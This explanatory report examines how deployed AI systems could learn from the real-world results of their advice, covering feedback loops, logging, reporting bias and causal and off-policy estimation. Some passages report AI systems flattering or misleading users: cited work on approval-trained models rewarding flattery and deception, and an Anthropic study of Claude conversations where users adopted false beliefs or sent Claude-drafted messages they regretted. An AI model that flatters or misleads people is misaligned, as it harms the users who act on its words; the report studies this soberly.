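# How deployed AI systems can learn from the real-world consequences of their outputs

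## What it means for a deployed AI to learn from consequences

A deployed AI system is one that its developer has released for other people to use. It learns from consequences when people act on its outputs and information about the results changes its later outputs. Most chatbots have instead learned chiefly from text that people wrote and from people's opinions of sample answers. After release, a typical chatbot does not change until its developer releases a new version, however good or bad its advice turns out to be.

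### The loop in five steps

Take a shop owner who sells to other businesses and asks an assistant how to get customers to pay their invoices on time. The answer suggests a reminder three days before each due date and a small discount for early payment. The owner tries both. Over the next six weeks some customers pay sooner than they used to, and others don't. For the assistant to learn anything from this, five things have to happen in order:

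1. The model answers the question.
2. A person acts on the answer.
3. The world responds: customers pay early, pay late, or take the discount and pay late anyway.
4. A trace of the result reaches the developer, perhaps because the owner comes back and mentions it, or because accounting software connected to the assistant records the payment dates.
5. The developer changes the model, so that the next shop owner is more likely to get the advice that worked.

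If any step in the loop is missing, the system does not learn from the consequences of its advice. If the assistant asks a clarifying question and the owner closes the window without answering, there is no advice to judge. If the owner reads the advice and ignores it, the payment dates do not show whether it was good, although a developer who saw only the dates could easily mistake them for a result of the advice. There is nothing to observe until the invoices fall due, and then the money goes into the owner's bank account, which the developer cannot see unless the owner connects it. Even a developer with a complete record of who paid and when may never train a model on it.

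The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Worley, 2024) applies them to AI with the example of a machine that makes paperclips. An open-loop machine keeps running the same way when production falls short, while a closed-loop machine receives the shortfall as an input and can adjust if someone designed it to respond usefully. An AI system is therefore closed-loop when the results of its outputs return to it and change its later outputs.

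In a comment on that post, Reynolds refined the idea by requiring that the system get back an evaluation of its output, not only the output itself. A chatbot takes its earlier replies as input when it writes the next one, but nothing in those replies shows whether they were any good. The loop does not have to be automatic, though. Worley points out that even an open-loop AI is usually part of a larger closed loop that includes people. For example, a developer can close the loop manually, though slowly, by reading complaints about bad invoice advice and writing better training examples.

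### The machine-learning terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a next piece according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are useful. Developers normally freeze the weights when they release the model, though some products, such as the coding tool Cursor, have replaced their models with retrained ones far more often than usual.

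A model can be thought of as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. The probability of answer y to question x is written π(y | x). Suppose that when a shop owner asks about late invoices, a model recommends reminders 50% of the time, late fees 30% of the time and discounts 20% of the time. Those percentages are a small part of its policy. Training that favoured reminders might change them to 65%, 20% and 15%. This report would count that change as learning because it alters the odds of each recommendation for every shop owner who asks afterwards.

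In reinforcement learning, each output is given a number called a reward, and training changes the model's weights to raise the average reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe reinforcement learning more loosely, as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. Their definition also covers a system that adapts within a conversation while its weights don't change.

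Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shaped the familiar chatbots. The model produces several answers to the same question, and people pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It can score far more answers than people could read, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Approval, outcomes and stored notes

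In RLHF, the reward r(x, y) depends only on the question x and the answer y. A reward that reflected consequences would need a third input, r(x, y, z), where z is what happened after somebody acted on the answer. The rater makes a choice before z exists, so can only guess at it.

Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits what a model can learn, since training cannot find a better strategy if the raters fail to recognise it as better. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment after the model acts. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. A language tutor could be rewarded based on the pupil's exam results.

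A reward is grounded if it is based on a consequence that has already happened, so human opinion can count as well as measurement. A person who reports that a cake tasted good has supplied a grounded reward, but an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good has not.

The same test applies to the invoice case. If the owner likes the answer's confident tone and clicks the thumbs-up button, that is an approval signal, an immediate reaction given before any customer has paid. If the owner writes back in six weeks to say that two customers now pay on time and one has taken its business elsewhere, that is a report of an outcome. The two can easily differ. An annoyed owner may like a stern letter threatening late fees that then loses a customer, and may not react at all to advice that works, such as sending the invoice on the day of delivery. Liang, Hu and colleagues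 (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate feedback can be a poor measure of how an exchange eventually affects the user, and that training on people's forecasts of the consequences rewards flattery and deception.

Silver and Sutton themselves blur the line between outcomes and approval when they include "likes" in their long list of grounded signals, alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption. Likes on a post that the shop published on the assistant's advice are an outcome of that advice, whereas a like on the advice itself is approval. The button may look the same in both cases, so a developer has to know what the person was reacting to and when.

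Some deployed systems do learn from users' approval. In May 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an update to ChatGPT had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This feedback helped change the model's weights, but it did not necessarily include information about whether ChatGPT's advice had worked.

Many assistants keep a file of facts about each user and consult it in later conversations, which can look a lot like learning but does not change the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer on why models do not keep improving after release, compares this with the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Anthropic's assistant Claude, for instance, keeps chat information in a database separate from its weights. A user's praise for an answer in the chat does not change the weights either.

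Suppose the shop owner reports that the discount failed, and the assistant stores a note about it. The assistant's next answer to that owner will probably leave out the discount, but another shop owner who asks the same question the next morning will get the old advice. The note closes the loop only for the first owner. Worley lists this as a difficulty for the distinction between open and closed loops, because a system can look open at one level and be closed at another. The note is useful to that owner, but it is a much smaller improvement than the model learning how to get invoices paid.

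### Why the number of users matters

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Alphabet results covered in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because one is weekly and the other is monthly. Those totals include many shop owners. CTV News reported in August 2026 that OpenAI claimed more than two million businesses as users.

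At this size, even rare events happen often. If only one in a million of OpenAI's weekly users asks about late invoices in a given week, that is still 1,200 people a week and more than 60,000 a year, which is more cases than any consultant sees in a career. Unusual failures also recur. For example, a discount might offend a particular kind of customer once in a thousand attempts, which a small trial would probably miss.

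These figures count the people who ask for advice, but learning from consequences depends on how many report what happened. If one in a hundred of those 1,200 people does, the developer gets 12 reports a week. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing advice that gets 60% of invoices paid on time from advice that gets 65% takes roughly 1,500 reports on each, even if people are assigned advice at random. Collecting that many would take nearly five years at 12 a week, or about six months if one person in ten reported back. A developer could therefore gain as much from a tenfold rise in the reporting rate as from a tenfold rise in users, and with over a billion users already, the reporting rate has far more room to grow. Claims about a "data flywheel", in which more use improves the model and a better model attracts more use, often overlook the reporting rate.

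Having more users does not shorten the wait for consequences either. An invoice with thirty-day terms takes thirty days to fall due whether the assistant has a thousand users or a billion. Silver and Sutton also note that medicines need real trials however clever their design, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

### How the idea developed

Machines learned from results long before chatbots existed. According to comments on Worley's post, factories have used neural networks in closed-loop process control since the mid-1990s, with strict limits on how far the controller may move any setting. Programs trained by reinforcement learning also mastered backgammon, chess and Go, where each game has a clear result and the program can play again immediately. Silver and Sutton concede that these methods did not carry over from simulations with one well-defined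 reward to open-ended problems in the world. Language models handled open-ended problems by learning from human text, and most of the field adopted that approach.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to make a chatbot learn from its own use. The "self-feeding chatbot" made small talk with crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. After each reply, it estimated how satisfied the person was from their response. If the estimate was above a threshold, the person's response became an example for the bot to imitate. If it was below, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the answer became a different kind of training example. The researchers then retrained the bot on everything it had collected.

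The bot had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding 120,000 from deployment raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the full set of 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Feedback collected after a round of retraining helped slightly more than the same amount collected all at once, presumably because it addressed the mistakes the bot was still making.

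The useful information came from the people the bot talked to. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3% when the team trained the bot on its own replies, and to 22.7% when they kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the other person.

This loop works and is one of the clearer demonstrations that deployment data can improve a model. But the feedback consisted of users' satisfaction and suggested wording, given within a turn or two. Small talk has almost no later results, so the experiment could not test whether a bot can learn from them. Lambert and Calandra describe a similar loop for later chatbots, in which developers retrain the reward model on user data between releases. They cite its use in ChatGPT to correct faults such as evasiveness and verbosity, which users can see in the response itself.

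By 2024 the closed loop had also become a safety question. Worley argued that an AI that cannot improve without a person is less dangerous because that person can intervene. He proposed a moratorium on autonomous systems that leave people out, especially those that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guessed that this might make the world 20% safer. One commenter objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling the technology, and Worley more or less accepted that description. He also admitted that anyone can build a closed-loop system by joining two open-loop ones, which would make the moratorium hard to enforce.

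Another commenter sketched a chatbot that would learn continuously by splitting its answers into factual claims, researching each one and training on the corrected version. The design drops any question without an agreed answer, such as what to wear tonight, and would presumably drop requests for advice on late invoices too. Checking answers against trusted sources is reasonable, but it doesn't show what happened to the people who followed the answers.

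Silver and Sutton's April 2025 essay is the most ambitious statement of the idea. They expect data from AI systems' own experience to eventually dwarf human data, and they say current systems give immediate responses "without any ability to measure or optimise the future consequences of their actions". Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

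That is strong evidence about mathematics, where a proof checker can quickly and correctly determine whether a proof is valid. Late payments are harder to learn from, because customers may pay late for many reasons and the assistant finds out weeks later, if at all. The essay responds that AI agents now act in the digital world themselves and so can observe more of what follows. This is partly right. An assistant that sends the payment reminders itself and has access to the owner's accounts has a record of the action and the payment date, which an assistant that only gives advice will lack. But the essay gives no example of an assistant that has learned from ordinary users' outcomes in this way, and its case for advice on matters like invoices remains a forecast.

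### Five questions to ask of a claim

When a company or a researcher says that a system learns from the consequences of its outputs, one question for each step of the loop will usually show how much of the claim holds:

1. Which output is supposed to have had the consequence, and did the developer keep a record of it?
2. How does the developer know that anyone acted on it?
3. What happened afterwards that the developer counts as the result, and had it already happened when the user gave the feedback?
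4. By what route does the result reach the developer, and for what share of the people who acted?
5. What changes because of it: the weights, and so the answers that everyone gets, or only the notes on one user?

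## Using logs to find out what happened after an answer

Developers rarely see the consequences of an AI system's answers directly, such as a customer paying an invoice. They must use logs of prompts, answers, follow-up messages, edits and actions to work out whether anyone took the advice and how it turned out. The evidence can take anywhere from seconds to months to arrive. Later evidence is usually more informative about the outcome, but it is harder to obtain and to connect to the original answer.

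### Traces of an outcome, from fastest to slowest

If the shop owner asks for a reminder email and copies the draft, the interface can record the click within seconds. The click suggests that the owner means to use the text, but it doesn't show that the email was sent or that anyone paid. If the owner edits the draft inside the product, the developer can also compare the two versions. A change from "we will charge a late fee" to "we may charge a late fee" is fairly specific evidence that the owner disliked the tone. Advice that the owner can follow without copying anything, such as sending invoices on the day of delivery, leaves no such record.

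The next message usually follows within a minute or two. Microsoft described an early method for using GPT-4 to read these messages at scale in its Copilot chatbot. GPT-4 generated reasons why users in sample conversations seemed satisfied or dissatisfied, condensed the reasons into a list of criteria, and then scored new conversations against the list. The researchers tested the method on conversations that users had also marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The method scored 77.4 on weighted F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100, compared with 74.1 for GPT-4 without the list and 17.8 for an RLHF reward model. Microsoft attributes the reward model's low score to the fact that such models are trained on other people's feedback, which may differ from that of the person in the conversation.

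Copilot's users often praised a good answer, and showed frustration or changed the subject after a mistake. But the method was tested against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it mostly infers whether people who didn't rate an answer approved of it. The exception is advice that works or fails at once, as when someone runs a suggested command and pastes back the error message, which reports an outcome. Follow-up messages are also noisy as training data, since people change the subject for many reasons.

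When advice takes days or weeks to show results, a return visit is the first time the user could know how it turned out. The owner may write that two customers now pay on time, or ask for a firmer letter because the polite one failed. A repeated question is an ambiguous clue, because the first answer may have failed or the owner may be asking about a new customer. Silence is even harder to interpret, because an owner whose customers have all paid has little reason to come back and say so.

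If the owner has connected their accounting software, the assistant receives the payment dates without anyone having to report them, and the dates cover failures as well as successes. They don't show whether the owner sent the reminder or what happens outside the account, such as a customer paying on time and then moving to another supplier.

Agents that can work with a user's email and purchases, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, fill part of that gap. When an agent sends the reminder itself, the log can include the exact wording, when it was sent and the customer's reply. An agent that buys supplies could also record a later refund.

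However, a developer cannot always see the data that its agent can. Apple Intelligence features can use data from a user's calendar and other apps, but Apple says it does not store what they process on its servers and cannot see it. Apple may record the approximate size of a request, the features involved and the time taken, but it could not tell from these whether a customer paid.

The traces that take longest to appear are in records that other organisations keep, such as bank payments, hospital test results and a software project's history, which shows whether maintainers merged, or accepted, code that an assistant wrote. These records are often the closest thing to a measured outcome, but each covers only part of what happened. Merged code may have bugs that surface months later. A blood test can show that a patient's cholesterol fell, but not whether the patient changed diet, started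 a drug or did both. The developer also needs permission to obtain the record and a way to tell which user it belongs to. Even a complete record doesn't show what would have happened without the advice. Estimating that requires a comparison, ideally a randomised one.

### Linking an answer to a later result

Suppose the assistant recommends an early-payment discount on 3 March and a customer pays on 9 April. The payment record has no reference to the assistant, so the developer has to link the payment to the recommendation.

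The simplest way to link an answer to its outcome is through the user's account. If the owner uses one account throughout, the developer can match the advice with later conversations and any connected payment records. The log also has to identify the particular answer. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories that users had exported from ChatGPT. These histories include an ID for each conversation and message, the time of creation and the model that wrote the reply. The model's name matters because the developer may have replaced that model before the result arrives.

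Few conversations can be linked to each other if users have no lasting identity in the logs. Karnam and colleagues compare their data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from a separate service. WildChat has over 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of them appear in only one conversation.

Timestamps let the developer limit the search to events within a set period after an answer. For an invoice with thirty-day terms, the developer might count payments in the sixty days after the advice. A shorter window would miss late payers, and a longer one would include more effects of other changes, such as a new bookkeeper. If the assistant made three different suggestions within the window, the timestamps can't show which one made a difference.

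Many assistants keep notes about each user. A note such as "suggested a 2% discount, 3 March" lets the assistant connect "that didn't work" to the right suggestion when the user comes back. If there is no note, the developer can have a model search old conversations for messages describing something that has already happened, then look back through the same account for the answer each message refers to.

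When reports are rare, this kind of search can easily return more false reports than real ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 conversations contain a report of a result. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will return 90 real reports and 99 false ones. A second, more careful check would remove many of the false ones, and it would only have to cover the 189 flagged conversations.

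The most direct method is to ask. Six weeks after giving the advice, the assistant could message the owner to ask whether they offered the discount and whether customers paid sooner. The first answer helps the developer distinguish advice that failed from advice the owner never tried. Many people will ignore the message, but the developer can choose whom to ask and when.

### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

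In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this a developer can learn from conversation text alone. The team, based mainly at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation had led someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

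They used Clio, a tool in which models read and summarise conversations so that researchers can study patterns without seeing any one person's chat. The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.
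3. The larger model wrote a structured summary of what Claude and the user had each done.
4. The software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group.

Most of the paper concerns conversations that could lead to harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. But in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, users appeared from the transcript to have acted against their own values. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They also reported what followed, including rejection, blocked numbers and worse arguments. The developer learned of these actual outcomes without connecting to any outside account.

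In another 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720), users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. In one group of about 50, the consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. A developer who searched only for complaints would have missed them, so a search for outcomes has to cover what happened to people as well as how they felt about it.

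Counts this small are sensitive to errors in either direction. Sharma and colleagues consider them a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so. They also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who sent the message and opened a new chat about it days later. The counts could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 ordinary conversations, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%. Over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, which supports the broad picture but is too coarse a test to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000.

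The search also looked only for harm. It did not count people who were glad they had sent a message Claude drafted, so it can't give a success rate for such messages. The results also varied widely by subject. According to Anthropic's own summary, signs of actual harm appeared in about 0.57% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in no more than about 0.1% of those about business and finance. People probably don't confide in the assistant about bad invoice advice the way they do about relationships.

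The team then compared these signs with users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average. The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs continued to rate Claude favourably. The fall is partly built into the method, because regret was one of the signs the model searched for, and people who express regret can be expected to click thumbs-down. This makes it weaker evidence that ratings become more accurate once people know the result.

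### How people's use changes over months and years

Exported chat histories let researchers follow one person for much longer. European data protection law gives people the right to obtain the data a company holds about them, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to request and donate theirs. The donated histories contain 138,000 conversations from between December 2022 and January 2026. Participants had been active for 714 days on average, which left ample time for the results of earlier advice to appear.

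Conversations also lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 hours for the most active WildChat users, presumably because some people returned to the same thread days or weeks later. This makes it easier to link advice to a later report of its result, since both are in the same thread.

People gradually brought more consequential matters to ChatGPT. Health and finance were the most common topics, at about 10% and 9%, and health grew by a third from the GPT-3.5 period to the GPT-4o period. By mid-2025 most participants had disclosed personal data, and they were disclosing more varied kinds of it. Later logs therefore probably contain more evidence of outcomes than earlier ones. A developer who compared users' reports of results from 2023 and 2025 could mistake users' greater openness for a change in how well the advice worked.

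In the paper, the share of conversations in which participants followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. These suggestions were about where the conversation should go next, such as an offer to draft the reminder email, and accepting that offer doesn't show that the owner sent the email.

The participants were also fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, and had agreed to share their histories for a few dollars. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered participants a personal report on their year of AI use. Their software removed personal details, people could delete anything beforehand, and the company processing the text agreed not to retain it. Some people still hesitated to share their histories because they worried about being judged. In total, 82 adults contributed 48,495 conversations from 2025.

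Fang and colleagues summarised each person's whole year of conversations at once and analysed only the user's side. They found existential and philosophical topics among 94% of heavy users and 45% of light users, but a yearly summary can't show whether people change as they use AI more. A study of outcomes would also need the dates and the assistant's answers, because a user's comment that "it didn't work" is of little use without the advice it refers to.

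### Why the people who report back give a misleading picture

People who report a result may differ from those who don't, and if successes and failures are reported at different rates, the success rate among reports can be far from the true one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300,000 shop owners follow the assistant's advice on getting customers to pay on time, and it works for 70% of them. Most of the owners it worked for get on with their work, and only 1% report back. Those it failed are more likely to return for help, and 4% report back. The logs would then contain 2,100 reported successes and 3,600 reported failures, a success rate of about 37%.

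| Result of the advice | Owners | Share who report back | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 210,000 | 1% | 2,100 |
| Failed | 90,000 | 4% | 3,600 |
| Total | 300,000 | 1.9% | 5,700 |

Only 2,100 of the 5,700 reports, or 37%, describe a success. A developer who took them at face value would conclude that the advice usually fails, and might train the model to stop giving it.

The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two reporting rates:

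reported odds of success = true odds × (reporting rate for successes ÷ reporting rate for failures)

The true odds here are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by one quarter gives 0.58, which corresponds to 37%. The formula does not include the number of users, so with three million owners, 37% of the 57,000 reports would still be successes. The margin of error would shrink from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.4, which would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Doubling both reporting rates would not correct the figure either.

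When a developer compares two suggestions, the bias cancels out if users report on both at the same rates, but different rates can make the worse one look better. Suppose that a stern letter works 75% of the time, and that users report 8% of its failures because losing a customer is so unpleasant. Only 27% of the reports about the letter would describe a success, against 37% for the discount, even though the letter gets more invoices paid.

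The bias can also go in the opposite direction if people like to share good news or are embarrassed to admit that they followed bad advice. Anthropic suspects that its thumbs data over-represents both notably helpful and notably bad conversations. The mix of conversations can also change over time. Signs of disempowerment became more common in the thumbs data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues point out that this could have happened without any change in how Claude affected people. As models improved, fewer users may have complained about simple failures, which would make other conversations a larger share of the data.

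If the developer knew the two reporting rates, it could use the formula in reverse to calculate the true success rate. The best way to estimate them is to contact a random sample of users and follow up with those who don't reply. If the developer asks 1,000 owners who took the advice, and 300 answer and 210 of those report success, the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 21%, if all the non-responders failed, to 91%, if they all succeeded. With 800 answers and 560 successes, the range narrows to between 56% and 76%. The same calculation for the full group of 300,000, of whom only 5,700 reported voluntarily, gives a range from 0.7% to 98.8%.

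Data from connected accounts avoids this problem for the users who connect them, because the software records payments whether they are early or late. But those users may be better organised than other shop owners, and their customers may pay sooner whatever the assistant recommends.

### Whose conversations a developer may use

Consent and retention rules remove more groups of people from the data. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that consumers could choose whether it trained on their chats. It extended retention to five years for those who agreed and kept the 30-day period for everyone else. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI could train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they switched this off, and it kept chats in their accounts until they deleted them. Both companies excluded business customers' data from training by default, and Microsoft used no enterprise data in its Copilot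 research.

The exclusion of businesses matters a great deal for learning from outcomes, because a company that connects its accounts, customer records and email to an assistant has unusually good evidence of what happened after the advice. Under these terms, the developer does not normally train on that evidence. The training data is more likely to include the shop owner on a personal account, who is less likely to have connected anything to the assistant.

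Developers can only compare an answer with its outcome if they still have the conversation when the outcome occurs. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days loses its advice about an invoice with 30-day terms on the day payment is due. Sharma and colleagues wanted to study a full year of Claude conversations, but ordinary conversations were no longer available. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Clicking either thumb shares the full text of the conversation with the company. Their only long-term record was therefore biased by which conversations users chose to rate.

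Apple previously said that it did not use people's "private personal data or user interactions" to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features. With the release of iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, it moved towards using more of its customers' data. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that Apple now asks people who turn on the new Siri AI for permission to use their text and audio, with the options "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now".

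*Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article in which Miller reports that Apple still collects the same types of data from users who agree, but can now use the data to train foundation models as well as Siri and Dictation. Users can withdraw later by turning off "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", according to Apple's *Search & Privacy*.

Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, which gives the detailed terms for the older version of this setting, shows how a company can keep conversations for a long time and still be unable to follow their consequences. Apple may keep the data for up to two years, and longer for the small share its reviewers have examined. It may also store the links a person opens from Siri's search results, which show some of what they did next. But when Siri passes a request to ChatGPT, Apple stores the question and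 only limited information about the reply, such as its approximate size.

Apple also files everything under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and has no connection to the user's account. This is good for privacy, but it removes the simplest link between an answer and its result. If a shop owner asked for advice on late invoices and complained five weeks later that it had failed, Apple could hold both messages with no shared identifier to connect them.

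## Working out whether the answer caused the outcome

Suppose an assistant recommended an early-payment discount to a shop owner in November, and the share of invoices that customers paid on time rose from 50% to 60% by January. The discount may have caused the rise, but there are other explanations. Customers may have had more cash after the holiday season. An owner careful enough to ask about late invoices may have chased late payers anyway. People also tend to ask for help after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever the assistant recommends.

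As with reporting bias, a larger log does not help. It would make the developer more certain of the average rise, but not of how much of it the advice caused.

### What would have happened without the advice

The effect of advice is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it, or with different advice (the counterfactual). For one shop, let Y(1) be the on-time share if the owner gets the discount advice, and Y(0) the share if the owner doesn't. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but the developer can observe only one of the two. It can estimate the average effect by comparing shops that got the advice with shops that didn't, as long as the two groups would otherwise have done equally well.

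In ordinary logs they often wouldn't have, because the model gives different advice to different people. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, illustrate the danger with the success rates of two treatments for kidney stones:

| Patients | Open surgery | Less invasive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
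| All | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Surgery for kidney stones did better than a less invasive treatment on both small and large stones, but worse overall. This happened because doctors mostly gave the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who do well with either. An assistant would produce the same pattern if it suggested discounts to shops with mild customer problems and stern letters to shops with severe ones, and discounts would look more effective than they are.

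The developer can compare shops with similar payment records, much as the table separates patients by stone size. But this corrects only for recorded differences, and the owner may know things about the customers that aren't in the log.

### Giving different users different answers at random

The standard solution is to choose at random who gets which answer. The season, the careful owners and the bad months then affect both groups about equally, as do causes nobody has thought of.

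A developer can randomly assign each user to one of two model versions, which tests the combined effect of all the differences between them. It can also keep one model and vary only its advice on a particular question. Either way, each user should stay in the same group throughout. If an owner gets the discount advice on Monday and the stern letter on Tuesday, the developer can't learn much about the effect of either.

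A company with many users can run such experiments cheaply. Unlike the sponsor of a drug trial, it doesn't have to recruit participants or pay for their treatment, because its users already come to the assistant for answers. The main drawbacks are the engineering work and the harm to people who get the worse answer. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Each experiment typically lasts between three days and three months.

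Small effects still require a lot of data. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the success rate is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the number of known outcomes that each group needs is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% therefore takes about 39,200 outcomes per group (7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001). If only 1% of users report back, each group needs about 3.9 million answers.

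A test on 7.8 million people is feasible for a change to the whole model, since that is less than 1% of OpenAI's weekly users. For advice on late invoices alone, at 1,200 questions a week, the test would take about 125 years. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take only about 380 outcomes per group, which could be collected in a little over a year. So a large developer can quickly find out whether a new model gives slightly better advice on average, but on most individual questions it can only detect big differences.

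The effect of advice is harder to detect when some users ignore it. If a discount raises the success rate by five points among owners who try it, but only one in five tries it, the whole group improves by one point, and the test needs about 25 times as many outcomes as it would if everyone tried it. Comparing only the people who followed each suggestion undoes the randomisation, because owners willing to send a stern letter may differ from those willing to offer a discount. Randomisation also doesn't remove reporting bias if one answer makes people more likely to report back than the other.

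### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Live tests are slow, and a developer with fifty candidate policies would like to rule out most of them using data it already has. Inverse propensity scoring is a way to do this by reweighting old results. The statistics behind it are older, but Bottou and colleagues applied it to Bing's advertising system, and Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, turned it into a method for training new policies from logs. The estimate is

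estimated reward = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged answers, rᵢ is the reward for answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, π₀ is the old policy and π₁ is the new one. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to give an answer, the reward for that answer is multiplied by four.

Suppose the old policy gave advice A to 800 users, of whom 40% succeeded, and advice B to 200 users, of whom 60% succeeded. The developer wants to know how a policy that gives B 80% of the time would do.

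| Advice | Successes | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80 |
| B | 120 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 480 |

The weighted successes add up to 560 across 1,000 users, so the new policy's estimated success rate is 0.56, while the old policy achieved 0.44. The developer gets this estimate without showing anybody an answer from the new policy.

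In this example, the developer could work out the old probabilities by counting, because every user had the same 20% chance of getting B. A real model's probabilities depend on the question. If it gave B mainly to shops whose customers were likely to pay anyway, the developer couldn't see this from the total of 200, and B would look better than it is. The developer therefore needs the probability of each answer at the time the model gave it. Language models already calculate these probabilities, but the developer has to either log them or keep the old model and its exact settings to recalculate them.

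*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how YouTube trained a video recommender on old logs. The team could not rely on recorded probabilities of each video being chosen, because some of the systems that had produced the logs did not choose at random and others were outside its control. It had to estimate the probabilities with a second model.

Bottou and colleagues tested the method on 22 million Bing search pages over five weeks. For each page, Bing randomly raised or lowered the minimum score an ad needed to appear above the search results. The researchers used the data to predict the effects of other minimums, then checked the predictions against a separate group of pages where the minimum was about 18% lower. The predictions closely matched the measured number of ads, clicks and revenue. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the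 results but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue. This is good evidence that the method works when the system varies one number and users respond within seconds.

Reweighting works much less well for answers the old policy rarely gave. Suppose it had given B to only 10 of the 1,000 users. Each of those results would have a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.01, or 80. If six of the ten succeeded, the estimate would again be 0.56, but it would be 0.40 with four successes and 0.72 with eight. The developer would be choosing a policy for everyone based on a couple of shops' results. If the old policy had never given B, no amount of its logged data could show how well B works.

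A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a maximum weight of 10, the estimate in the example falls from 0.56 to 0.14. Bottou and colleagues instead drop the results with extreme weights and calculate how much difference those results could have made. Without the ten users who got B, the developer knows only that the new policy's success rate is between 0.08 and 0.88. Because the range is this wide due to the dropped B results, more of the same data will not help much, and the developer needs to try B more often.

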